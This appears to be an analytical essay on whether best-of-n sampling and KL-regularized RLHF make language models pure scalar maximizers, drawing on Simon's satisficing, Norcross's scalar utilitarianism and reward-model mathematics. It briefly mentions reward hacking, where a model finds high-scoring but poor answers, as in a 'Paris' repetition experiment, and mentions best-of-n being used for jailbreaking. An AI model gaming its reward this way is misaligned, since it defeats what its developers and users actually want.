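# Relative maximization in best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized policy optimization

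## Best-of-n sampling, the KL penalty and the charge of pure maximization

Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized training are two ways of using a numerical score to get better answers from a language model. In best-of-n sampling, a system drafts several answers to the same prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. KL-regularized training changes the model itself, making high-scoring answers more probable while a penalty keeps its behaviour close to what it was before. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who introduced the measure of difference that the penalty uses.) Developers use both methods to make chat assistants more helpful, less likely to produce harmful output and better at mathematics.

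Both methods depend on how answers compare with one another, and in their plain form neither checks whether the winning answer is good enough to give. Concluding from this that they are pure maximizers, which take the highest-scoring option whatever its score, requires several steps, some much weaker than others.

### The reference model and the reward

A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give to a prompt and produces an answer by sampling according to those probabilities. It samples one token at a time, each conditional on the text before it, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. The *reference model* is the language model from which sampling or training starts, expressed as a probability distribution over whole answers. Best-of-n sampling draws its candidate answers from the reference model, and KL-regularized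 training uses it as a fixed baseline for comparison.

In practice, the reference model has usually had further training beyond predicting internet text. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it is most often a model that has already learned from example answers how to respond to instructions. It can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and adjusts to their scores. If developers use such a checkpoint, staying near the reference only means staying near the result of the previous round, so small changes can add up to a large one over several rounds.

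The *reward* is a single number given to an answer to a particular prompt. Developers use it to pick the winner in best-of-n and to steer the model in training. For qualities that are hard to write down, such as tone or helpfulness, the number usually comes from a reward model, which is a language model refitted to output one score and trained on human judgements about which of two answers is better. This training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. For mathematics and code, a checking rule can supply the number instead, typically 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.

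A small example will serve throughout. For some prompt, the reference model can give only four answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 |

Without best-of-n sampling or further training, the model gives A half the time and D one time in twenty, and its average reward is 0.75. The likelier answers have lower rewards, as expected on a prompt that is hard for the model. The table doesn't show whether D is a good answer. Suppose the prompt is a question about drug interactions and the rewards come from a model trained on human judgements of which answer is better. D might be correct and complete, with C, B and A each missing a little more. Or all four answers might be dangerously wrong, with D the least misleading. The human judgements could produce the same four rewards in either case.

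### Best-of-n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the standard definition. Draw $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ independently from the reference model for prompt $x$, and return

$$y = y_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_{k} \; r(x, y_k),$$

where $r$ is the reward. With $n = 1$ the procedure is just the reference model. The maximum runs over the drafts in hand and not over everything the model could have written: if four draws in the example happen to come out A, B, A, A, the system returns B, and the existence of C and D makes no difference.

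Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, but each question takes $n$ answers' worth of computation when the model is used. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. Best-of-n can also supply training data. Beirami and colleagues recount that Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 model on answers selected by best-of-n, and several research groups have since trained models to imitate best-of-n's output with a single draw. Others have used the procedure for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. The definition allows this because the procedure works with any score.

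### The KL penalty

Training a model on reward alone tends to go wrong, because the reward is a stand-in for what people want and a model can find answers that score well without being good. The usual precaution is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. The size of the move is the *KL divergence* of the trained model $\pi$ from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

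The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under that model than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the trained model puts much of its probability on answers that the reference model almost never gives. Swapping the two models can change the value, so it is not a true distance.

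The KL-regularized objective is expected reward minus this divergence times a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, and $\beta$ is its strength. Developers use this objective mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT. Lambert describes the recipe of that period, which came from OpenAI's InstructGPT. Developers fitted a reward model to human comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, then trained the language model against it on about 31,000.

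In the example, $\beta$ determines whether a model that always answers D scores higher than the reference model. Its expected reward is 3, and its divergence from the reference model is $\log(1/0.05)$, also almost exactly 3. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty cancels nearly all of the reward, leaving an objective value of about 0, lower than the 0.75 that the reference model gets without further training. At $\beta = 0.1$ the objective value is about 2.7, well above the reference model's. Neither model is optimal at either setting; the optimal distribution has a closed form.

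Best-of-n has no such penalty, but it also stays close to the reference model. Its KL divergence from that model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for sixteen drafts. Many earlier papers used that expression as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) treat both best-of-n and the outcome of reward-based training as "tiltings" of one starting distribution, meaning that the possible answers stay the same but probability shifts towards those that score higher. They find that, within this family, best-of-n comes close to the best attainable trade-off between beating the starting model in head-to-head comparisons and staying near it. This similarity is a good reason to consider the charge of pure maximization against both methods together, though it may not apply equally to each.

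### The charge

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, make a version of the complaint against best-of-n. When a labeller picks the better of two answers, the choice shows which one the labeller prefers but not whether either is acceptable. A reward model trained on such choices can rank answers, but it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one that was preferred to something worse. Best-of-n may then end up "selecting the least bad of many unacceptable options". Their example is a customer-service chatbot that gives a reply that follows company policy but doesn't help the customer, when it should have handed the query to a human agent.

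Rho and Lee worry only about reliability. The claim that best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized training produce pure scalar maximizers is stronger.

1. The reward carries information only about which answer is better.
2. Best-of-n and KL-regularized training use only those comparisons.
3. A method that uses only comparisons has no notion of good enough.
4. A chooser with no notion of good enough is a pure scalar maximizer.

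Therefore both methods produce pure scalar maximizers.

The argument needs a premise about the reward as well as one about the methods, because fixing the reward alone would not fix best-of-n. Even if every score above zero meant "acceptable" and every score below it meant "unacceptable", plain best-of-n would still return the highest-scoring answer in the batch, even if its score was negative. Rho and Lee therefore let labellers reject all the answers on offer, which gives the reward a meaningful zero, and add a sampling step that compares the highest-scoring answer with a threshold.

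Premise 1 is a claim about where scores come from, discussed in the section on learned rewards. It is plausible for scores fitted to human comparisons, but much less plausible for a rule that marks a sum right or wrong, because a score of 1 then means the answer is correct regardless of the other drafts.

Premise 2 uses the word "comparisons" for both methods, but they compare candidates differently. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so changing D's reward from 3 to 300 doesn't change which draft it returns from any given batch. The KL-regularized objective also depends on the size of the gaps between scores and on the reference probabilities, which are not judgements of quality. The section on the KL-regularized optimum explains what that objective uses, and the section on batches in which every candidate is bad explains what best-of-n uses.

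A ranking functions much like a threshold if it includes "I don't know" as an answer and places it below every acceptable answer and above every unacceptable one. Premise 3 looks true almost by definition, but the section on abstention tests it against such cases.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which is false as stated. Best-of-1 has no threshold for a good enough draft, yet it doesn't maximize, because it returns its only draft whatever the score. A defender of the argument can restrict the premise to choosers that rank their options, but then has to say how closely a chooser must follow its ranking to count as a maximizer. A KL-regularized model that still occasionally gives A is an obvious test case. The next section examines the premise by contrasting maximizing with satisficing, which means settling for an option that meets a threshold. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025)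 takes this idea from the psychology of human choice and uses it as a model for aligning language models. A later section returns to premise 4 with rules that fall between maximizing and satisficing.

### What "maximizer" could refer to

Another weakness of the conclusion is that "maximizer" can refer to a selection rule, a training objective or a trained model, and what is true of one may not be true of another.

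The selection rule in best-of-n is a maximizer in the plainest sense, a few lines of code that take a list of scores and return the position of the largest. The language model that generated the drafts needs no preferences for this to work, and it would have generated the same drafts if the code had returned the position of the smallest.

Every training objective has a maximizer, even one that rewards reaching a threshold and nothing beyond it, so it is more useful to look at which distribution of answers achieves the maximum than to ask whether an objective is maximized. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares this distribution with and without a KL penalty. With expected reward alone, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie, which in the example would mean D every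 time. With the KL penalty, the best possible model is an updated version of the reference distribution and still produces a spread of answers. The post treats the collapse onto one answer as a flaw in the plain objective that even a perfect reward would not fix.

One commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that the best action is not random and that a model should usually pick the output that looks best given its beliefs. In the commenter's view, people who want variety should write it into the reward. The post's author replied that the answer depends on whether one wants a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a distribution over texts. They disagree about how sharply a model should favour the top answer. That question could be settled either way without adding a threshold to the objective, which is some reason to think that lacking a threshold and being a pure maximizer are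 separate matters.

Finally, an algorithm produces the trained model by adjusting billions of numerical weights in the direction of the objective. The model only approximates the target. According to the same post, a language model of the usual design generally cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. The model can also deviate from the target in unintended ways. In a 2021 experiment by Khalifa and colleagues that the post reproduces, the reward was 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other, with no KL penalty. Countless different sentences would have earned the full reward, and repeating the word earned nothing extra, yet the trained model settled into a narrow range of outputs that repeated "Paris" as often as possible. This behaviour was more extreme than anything the objective called for, and nobody could have predicted it from the formula. The four premises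 are about methods, so even if all of them held, a conclusion about the trained model would need separate evidence, which is discussed in the section on whether the trained model itself maximizes.

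## Maximizing, satisficing and scalar standards of choice

Premise 4 of the charge was that a chooser with no notion of good enough is a pure scalar maximizer. The phrase "scalar maximizer" combines ideas from two literatures. Economists developed maximizing and satisficing as rules for choosing an option, while the scalar view comes from moral philosophy and describes how options compare, regardless of what anyone chooses.

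To maximize is to choose an option that is at least as good as every other available option. If $M$ is the menu and $v$ gives each option's value, a maximizer picks some $a$ in $M$ such that $v(a) \ge v(b)$ for every $b$ in $M$. If several options tie for the best, choosing any of them counts as maximizing. The definition does not require $v(a)$ to reach any minimum value.

### Simon's aspiration level

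In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected to maximizing as an account of how people decide. A maximizer has to assign a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently and, in the usual version of the theory, know how likely each outcome is. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could, when a choice is at all complicated. He proposed a cruder payoff with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, divided at what psychologists call the aspiration level. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, considers offers as they arrive and takes the first that is good enough. A year later Simon was using the word "satisfice" for this kind of choice.

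A two-valued payoff treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, although any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at once, because he may have to accept or refuse each one before he sees the next. The two-valued payoff can also be a fair approximation to a finer one, if extra money matters less and less above a certain point. It also saves a great deal of work. Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for a good move instead of the best one.

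In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a long run of poor offers eventually makes a poor offer acceptable. Someone whose level falls fast enough will eventually be hard to distinguish from someone with no standard. The chooser can instead keep the level fixed and look for options he had not considered, which Simon associates with persistence.

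Simon also describes a seller who may get several offers on the same day. He takes the highest if it beats his acceptance price, and otherwise keeps the house and sets a new price in the morning. He maximizes among the day's offers but will not sell below his threshold. Rho and Lee add a step of the same form to best-of-n, comparing the highest-scoring draft with a threshold.

In an appendix, Simon derives the best acceptance price for a house seller who knows how likely each offer is. Today's price should equal what the seller can expect to get if he keeps the house today and sets his later prices optimally. Accepting any offer above that price maximizes the expected sale price. A procedure that uses a threshold can therefore be a way of maximizing, as discussed further in a later section on costly search. Simon doubted that real sellers know these probabilities. They start with a high price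 and adjust it as offers come in.

### Satisficing in ethics

Utilitarians judge actions by how much good they produce, usually measured as happiness. On the traditional version, an action is right if it produces at least as much good as any alternative available to the agent, and otherwise it is wrong. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross (2006) illustrates a problem with this standard using the example of a doctor who hears of an epidemic in a remote village. Going there would do the most good, but at great risk to his life. Traditional utilitarianism implies that staying at home would be wrong, which many people find harsh, and that going would be no more than his duty.

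Michael Slote's answer, published in 1984 and developed in a book the next year, was that an action can be right if it produces enough good, even when a better one is available. As Norcross presents the view, how much good is enough can depend on how much the agent would have to sacrifice to do better. The doctor may stay at home if helping means risking his life, but if a box of tablets would save the village, he has to send it. Slote goes further than Simon, whose seller settles because he doesn't know what the next offer will be. Slote's agent may know exactly which option is best and still do nothing wrong by not choosing it.

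Ben Bradley objected to this permission in 2006. In a hypothetical case of the kind he had in mind, ten villagers will recover if the doctor does nothing, and eight recoveries count as enough. A bare threshold then permits the doctor to deliberately make things worse by spoiling two doses of medicine, because eight people still recover. Bradley argued that every version of satisficing he could formulate permits such gratuitous prevention of good, including versions that take personal sacrifice into account.

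A satisficer will want to let people settle for less only when doing more would require a sacrifice. But if the sacrifice merely lowers the threshold, everything above the new threshold is allowed, including spoiling the doses. Richard Yetter Chappell's "willpower satisficing" instead sets the threshold on effort, so an agent must do at least as much good as he could with a reasonable amount of effort. Leaving the cupboard shut takes no effort and ten people recover, so spoiling the doses is wrong. This rules out pointless harm, but "enough" now describes only the effort, and the agent's result must still be compared with the best one that effort could have achieved.

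### Norcross's case against the line

Norcross defends a view that Slote named "scalar morality". On this view, actions are better or worse than one another by larger or smaller amounts, and there is no further fact about whether any of them is right or required.

Norcross's main argument supposes that people have a duty to give 10 per cent of their income to charity. Smith is deciding between 9 and 10 per cent and Jones between 11 and 12, and the extra one per cent is $5,000 for each. If the line between right and wrong mattered in itself, it would be more important to persuade Smith to give more, because only Smith would cross it. A utilitarian, who cares about getting money to people who need it, should consider the two equally important. Norcross then changes the amounts, so that Smith is choosing between $9,000 and $10,000, with $10,000 as the line, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000.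 If crossing the line has any real weight, it should make up for a small loss elsewhere, and Norcross says no utilitarian would accept the result that persuading Smith is better even though persuading Jones would raise a dollar more.

He adds that a line drawn anywhere on the scale is arbitrary, even at the top. People do care more about the gap between first and second in a race than about the gap between seventh and eighth, but they also give medals to the first three, and could just as easily honour all three equally. These practices are conventions, so the argument counts against "an action is right only if it is the best" as much as against "an action is right if it is good enough". The best-known defender of scalar evaluation rejects the duty to maximize along with every other threshold.

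In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, a reply to four critics, Norcross (2025) repeats a case from his 2020 book that makes the same point about a person's own choices. A utilitarian wakes up with a hangover and remembers two decisions from the day before, each between two options. In one, the better option was the best available and was worth 10 more units of happiness than the other. In the other decision, the better option was worth 11 more units but was only second best overall, because he had already ruled out the best one. He knows that a friend talked him into the better option in only one of the decisions, but he can't remember which. He should hope it was the one with the 11-unit difference, even though he would then have done the right thing in neither decision.

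Norcross does accept one natural dividing point. A state of affairs is good if the experiences in it add up to more than zero, where a being's experience counts as positive if it is better than no experience and negative if it is worse. This zero is not arbitrary, but he denies that it matters much. He imagines two gods who are each about to toss a coin to decide which world to create. Bart is deciding between a world worth +1 and a world worth −1, and Lisa between a world worth +1 and a world worth a billion. Anyone with time to talk to only one of them should talk to Lisa, because far more value is at stake in her choice, even though only Bart might create a world below zero.

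Norcross makes clear that this argument is addressed to people who already believe that only consequences count. Others may have a reason to draw a line that his examples don't address. He notes that lying and breaking a promise are not naturally matters of degree. Someone who thinks that a dangerously wrong answer about drug interactions breaches a duty to the person asking can draw a line there without picking an arbitrary point on a scale of goodness.

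### Better than what?

If there is no line, it is unclear what people mean when they call an action good. In *Good and bad actions* (1997), Norcross argued that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can only judge an action better or worse than something else the agent could have done. Strictly speaking, they can't compare it with an action by another person or at another time.

Norcross's later account explains ordinary talk of right, good and harmful actions as comparison with a baseline. To call an action right is to claim that it is at least as good as the appropriate alternative, and the conversation determines which alternative that is. In one of his cases, an agent faces a row of numbered buttons. Button 99 causes a victim terrible pain, and each lower number causes less, down to none for button 0. If the agent presses nothing, the pain will be very slightly worse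 than with 99. The agent presses 99, which helps the victim a little compared with doing nothing but hurts her badly compared with pressing 0. Norcross expects that in almost any conversation the baseline would be button 0, since it was as easy to press as 99, and so "the agent harmed her" would be true. But he thinks the word "harmed" adds nothing to the moral assessment, because anyone who knows that pressing 99 was the second-worst option, and vastly worse than pressing 0, already knows everything about the morality of the choice.

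People can also disagree about the baseline while agreeing on every comparison. Suppose someone rescues seven people from a burning building and could have saved ten, though each extra rescue would have added danger. Two speakers might rank the options identically, yet one calls the rescue good because ten was too much to expect, and the other calls it bad because ten was a reasonable expectation.

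The four answers about drug interactions from the previous section have the same ambiguity. If all four are dangerous, D is better than A, B and C but may be worse than saying nothing, so whether returning D was a good act depends on whether saying nothing counts as an alternative. A fixed acceptability threshold requires more than a ranking of the answers to one prompt, because the same score has to mean the same thing on different occasions. Norcross thinks such a scale exists for states of affairs but not for actions. The next section discusses whether a learned reward has one.

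### Can a ranking guide action?

Critics of the scalar view usually object that morality is supposed to tell people what to do. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, grants that a scalar theory can guide action to some extent but argues that giving up the word "ought" would be a serious loss. He uses Tim Mulgan's Magic Game, in which Achilles is in a locked room with a keypad and a screen showing how many people live below the poverty line. Whatever number he types, that many people will rise above the line and the door will open. Every number takes the same negligible effort, and he sacrifices nothing. A maximizing utilitarian can give Achilles a conclusive reason to type the number on the screen. A scalar utilitarian can only say that typing it is the best option, which Lawlor finds too weak.

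Norcross answers that guiding action means giving reasons for it, and reasons vary in strength. If someone thinks cauliflower is healthier than pizza, that belief affects what she eats even if she doesn't think she has to eat cauliflower. The bigger she thinks the difference is, the more the belief affects her choice.

Gerald Lang argues in *Should Utilitarianism Be Scalar?* (2013) that this concession brings requirements back. If there are stronger reasons to choose better options, it is hard to keep those reasons from becoming requirements. In Achilles' case, every reason favors typing the same number, and it is not obvious what "you ought to type it" would add.

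Lang also uses the charity argument against the scalar view. Zeus can arrange for Jones to give 20 per cent and Smith nothing, or for each of them to give 10. The total is the same, so a utilitarian Zeus is indifferent, even though both men do their duty only in the second arrangement. But he is equally indifferent to the fact that it is better for Jones to give 20 than 10. If his indifference proves that rightness is not fundamental to utilitarianism, it seems to prove the same of betterness, which is the scalar view's own foundation.

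*A Defense of Scalar Utilitarianism* has a good answer to the Zeus case. It points out that a concern for right action would have made Zeus prefer the second arrangement, which contains two right actions while the first contains only one. The comparisons between gifts favour neither arrangement overall, so Zeus could care about all of them and still be indifferent. The paper does make a concession on requirements, however, proposing that the scalar view includes demands to do one thing over another, built out of comparisons.

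Shelly Kagan, one of the critics in the 2025 exchange, accepts that being required is not an extra reason for doing something. But he thinks an agent who learns that an act is required learns that the reasons for it are decisive, which settles what to do. Norcross denies that there is any such property. He argues that if conforming perfectly to morality means acting on the strongest reasons, it is the same as maximizing. If it means something else, he asks what that is.

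Nobody in this dispute has shown that ranking options amounts to instructing someone which to choose. Lawlor's complaint depends on the two being different. Lang needs to show that an option's being better gives us a reason to choose it, and that such reasons amount to demands. This further step matters most in assessing the charge against best-of-n.

### The ranking and the rule

A ranking shows how options compare, but choosing among them also requires a rule, and "take the best" is only one possible rule. Norcross remarks that few people care about doing the best they can, and someone may accept Norcross's whole ranking and still mostly pick options some way below the top. He also doesn't object to people living by rules that set a threshold. Norcross (2020), in *Morality by degrees*, allows that many people find it easier to follow simple commands than to weigh reasons of different strengths.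 The best place to set the threshold might then differ between societies, depending on the results in each.

A scalar maximizer combines a scalar evaluation with a maximizing rule. The inference in premise 4, from the evaluation to the rule, fails even under the earlier restriction to choosers that rank their options. For example, a diner might always order her second-favourite dish so that her companion can have the favourite. She goes entirely by her ranking and has no notion of good enough, yet she never picks the best dish on that ranking. She may be maximizing something else, such as enjoyment and courtesy combined, but almost any behaviour maximizes something in that sense, and the charge against best-of-n was about the reward, not a quantity chosen afterwards to fit. The premise therefore needs to specify that the chooser's rule is to pick the top option on the ranking in question.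 Best-of-n meets that condition for the drafts it has sampled.

A system can use a threshold and still maximize. Simon's seller, who gets several offers a day, sets a minimum price and takes the highest offer that meets it. Finding a threshold in a system therefore doesn't show whether it maximizes among the options that pass.

### Three tests on a small menu

A rule's name can mislead, so it helps to test the rule by changing the menu and seeing what happens to the choice. A café lists toast, soup and curry, in that order, and a customer would score them 4, 6 and 8. For rules that need an acceptability threshold, the threshold is 5.

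The shift test lowers every score by the same amount $c$. This can't change a maximizer's choice, because $v(a) - c \ge v(b) - c$ holds exactly when $v(a) \ge v(b)$ does. It can change a choice based on a fixed threshold $t$, because $v(a) \ge t$ can be true while $v(a) - c \ge t$ is false. The second test removes the best option, and the third adds a better one.

| Rule | Menu as printed | Every score 4 lower | Curry sold out | Pie (9) added at the end |
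|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | Curry | Curry | Soup | Pie |
| Take the first dish scoring at least 5 | Soup | Nothing | Soup | Soup |
| Take the best, if it scores at least 5 | Curry | Nothing | Soup | Pie |
| Take the second best | Soup | Soup | Toast | Curry |
| Scalar evaluation with no rule | No choice; curry ranks first | Same order, same gaps | Soup ranks first | Pie ranks first |

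The test can reveal a threshold only if the shift is large enough to change which options pass it. If every score drops by half a point, soup still passes at 5.5, and the customer who takes the first acceptable dish still orders it. If every score drops by 2, soup fails and she reads on to the curry. A single shift that leaves the choice unchanged is therefore weak evidence that a rule has no threshold. The test also fails to detect a threshold that moves with the scores. If a bad week at this café has lowered the customer's aspiration level by 4, she will order the soup again.

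The shift must also cover every option, including leaving. Suppose going home unfed scores 5 however the kitchen is doing. If a bad night lowers every dish by 4 points, curry scores 4 and a pure maximizer goes home because that option now scores higher. This makes him look like someone with a standard that curry fails to meet. The same confusion can arise when a language model's possible answers include declining to answer.

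Removing the best dish is most useful when repeated. With the curry gone, the first three rules in the table all lead to soup. Once the soup is gone too, the maximizer eats toast, while customers following either of the two threshold rules go home. In the addition test, the position of the new dish matters because the customer who takes the first acceptable dish stops reading before she reaches the pie. If the pie were at the top of the menu, she would order it, and her choice would look like a maximizer's.

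The third rule in the table, that of Simon's seller with several offers a day, responds to the pie and to the missing curry exactly as a maximizer does, and only the shift reveals its threshold. By contrast, a uniform shift never changes the choice of the customer who takes the second-best dish, even though she never orders the best one.

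## Why learned rewards do not say what is good enough

The shift test works on the café customer because she uses a fixed scale on which 5 is the lowest acceptable score. A reward model trained on human comparisons starts without such a scale. This supports premise 1 of the charge, that the reward carries information only about which answer is better. Premise 2, that best-of-n and KL-regularized training use only those comparisons, has to be tested separately for each method.

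### What comparisons leave open

Written out, the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

In the example with four answers, D scores one point more than C, so the formula predicts that labellers prefer D to C 73 per cent of the time. D's three-point lead over A gives 95 per cent. Now add $c(x)$ to every reward, where $c(x)$ can be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the answer:

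$$[r(x,y_1) + c(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + c(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$
$$\text{so } P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \text{ stays the same for every pair.}$$

Developers fit the reward model by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the labelled pairs, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. A constant added to both rewards cancels in this difference too. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for A to D therefore fit any set of human choices exactly as well as rewards of −10, −9, −8 and −7.

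Collecting more comparisons doesn't show which scores are good enough. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the fitted reward converges to the true one, but only up to an additive constant. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call this a well-known under-specification and note that earlier developers normalized their rewards to average zero. A score of zero then means roughly "typical of the answers in the data", and a typical answer may be dangerous.

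A fitted reward model still outputs a definite number. In Lambert's sample code, the model ends in a linear layer, which by default adds a constant to every score, and the comparisons never change that constant. Because the same network scores every prompt, it may give low scores to bad answers across many prompts, and a developer might find a cut-off that works tolerably well. But labellers never compare answers to different prompts, so the training data provides no check on whether scores are consistent across prompts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a 2026 paper on reward models, says that scores of this kind make it hard to set a trustworthy acceptance threshold.

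Comparisons give more than a ranking, because a 95 per cent preference implies a larger reward gap than a 73 per cent one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, warns against reading these gaps as strength of preference. Labellers may split about evenly because two answers are equally good, or because the difference is hard to spot, as when one answer is fluent but subtly misleading. The Bradley–Terry formula assigns a small gap in both cases.

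Uneven attention can reverse the order of the fitted scores. In Xing's example with three answers, most labellers pick the better answer in every pair, but they notice the second-best answer's advantage over the worst far more readily than the best answer's advantage over the worst. The second-best answer then gets the highest fitted score. Xing also found cyclic patterns, beyond what sampling noise would explain, in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. No single score can represent a cycle. Premise 1 therefore leaves out the gaps and also relies on the fitted reward's order, which may be wrong.

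### What each method ignores

Suppose the reward model's zero is arbitrary. KL-regularized training is unaffected, because adding $c(x)$ to every reward raises the expected reward by $c(x)$ whatever the model does, and the KL penalty doesn't involve the reward at all. The formula for the optimal distribution makes the cancellation explicit:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

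$Z(x)$ is the normalizing sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding $c(x)$ to the rewards multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so their ratio stays the same. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the optimal model gives D about 29 per cent of the time whether the rewards run from 0 to 3 or from −10 to −7.

The size of the gaps between rewards does matter. Doubling the rewards to 0, 2, 4 and 6 preserves their order but raises D's probability from 29 to 65 per cent.

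Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, depends on the missing zero. It trains the language model straight from human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula above gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation to estimate because it sums over everything the model could write. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula and developers don't have to compute it. The first term on the right then serves as an implicit reward. This reward is zero when the trained model is exactly as likely to give an answer as the reference model, whether or not the answer is acceptable.

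Best-of-n discards even more information, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Doubling the scores, cubing them or replacing each with its rank would leave the winner of every batch of drafts unchanged. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on how best-of-n goes wrong, uses only this ranking in its proofs, so its results hold under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores.

Best-of-n therefore does equally well on every prompt when success is measured by how the winner's reward ranks among the model's own answers. If no two answers tie, the winner of $n$ drafts outranks, on average, a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of those answers, which puts it at the 94th percentile for sixteen drafts. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses this percentile to measure answer quality and notes that ties can only lower the average. A 94th-percentile answer can be excellent or useless, depending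 on how well the model handles the prompt.

### Scoring an answer against its group

Reinforcement learning can build the comparison into each training step. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, the model being trained samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt. Each answer then gets a *group-relative advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

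Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average instead. GRPO's usual objective also includes a KL penalty.

Suppose four answers to a prompt get rewards of −3, −2, −2.5 and −2.5. Their mean is −2.5 and their standard deviation, with the squared deviations averaged over all four, is about 0.354. The advantages are

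$$\frac{(-0.5,\ +0.5,\ 0,\ 0)}{0.354} \approx (-1.41,\ +1.41,\ 0,\ 0).$$

Four answers to another prompt score 7, 8, 7.5 and 7.5. The mean is now 7.5, but the deviations and advantages are the same as before. Training encourages the answer that scored −2 as strongly as the one that scored 8, and it discourages the one that scored 7. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that GRPO reinforces an answer only if it beats its group's average. The average works like the baselines in Norcross's account of ordinary talk, except that it depends on which answers the model happened to sample.

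Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. The table shows three changes to the rewards of A, B, C and D. Its last column assumes a group containing each answer once.

| Change to the rewards | Bradley–Terry predictions | KL-regularized optimum | Best-of-n winner | Group-relative advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to all four | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Double all four | More one-sided | Shifts towards D | Same | Same |
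| Raise D from 3 to 300 | D wins almost always | D almost every time | Same | Different |

In the bottom row, C's advantage falls from +0.45 to −0.57, although C's own reward stays at 2. Training would have encouraged C, but now discourages it because another answer in the group received a higher reward.

Some developers have concluded that a reward for GRPO needs no absolute scale. Yang and colleagues work on machine translation, where judges that score each translation separately often give the same top mark to translations of quite different quality. The advantages are then all zero and the model learns nothing. They instead use a reward model that reads the whole group of translations together and scores them against one another, so scores from different groups are not comparable. Scoring translations together also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average ranking accuracy from 56 to 70 per cent.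 But to measure how good the trained systems were, they scored translations separately, with a human translation as a fixed point of comparison.

### Groups in which every answer fails

A checking rule behaves differently from a learned reward when all the answers are bad. The learned rewards of −3, −2, −2.5 and −2.5 may belong to four wrong answers, and GRPO will still train the model towards the least bad of them. A pass/fail rule gives all four a 0, which is also the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens when all four pass. In both cases, a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the model towards the reference.

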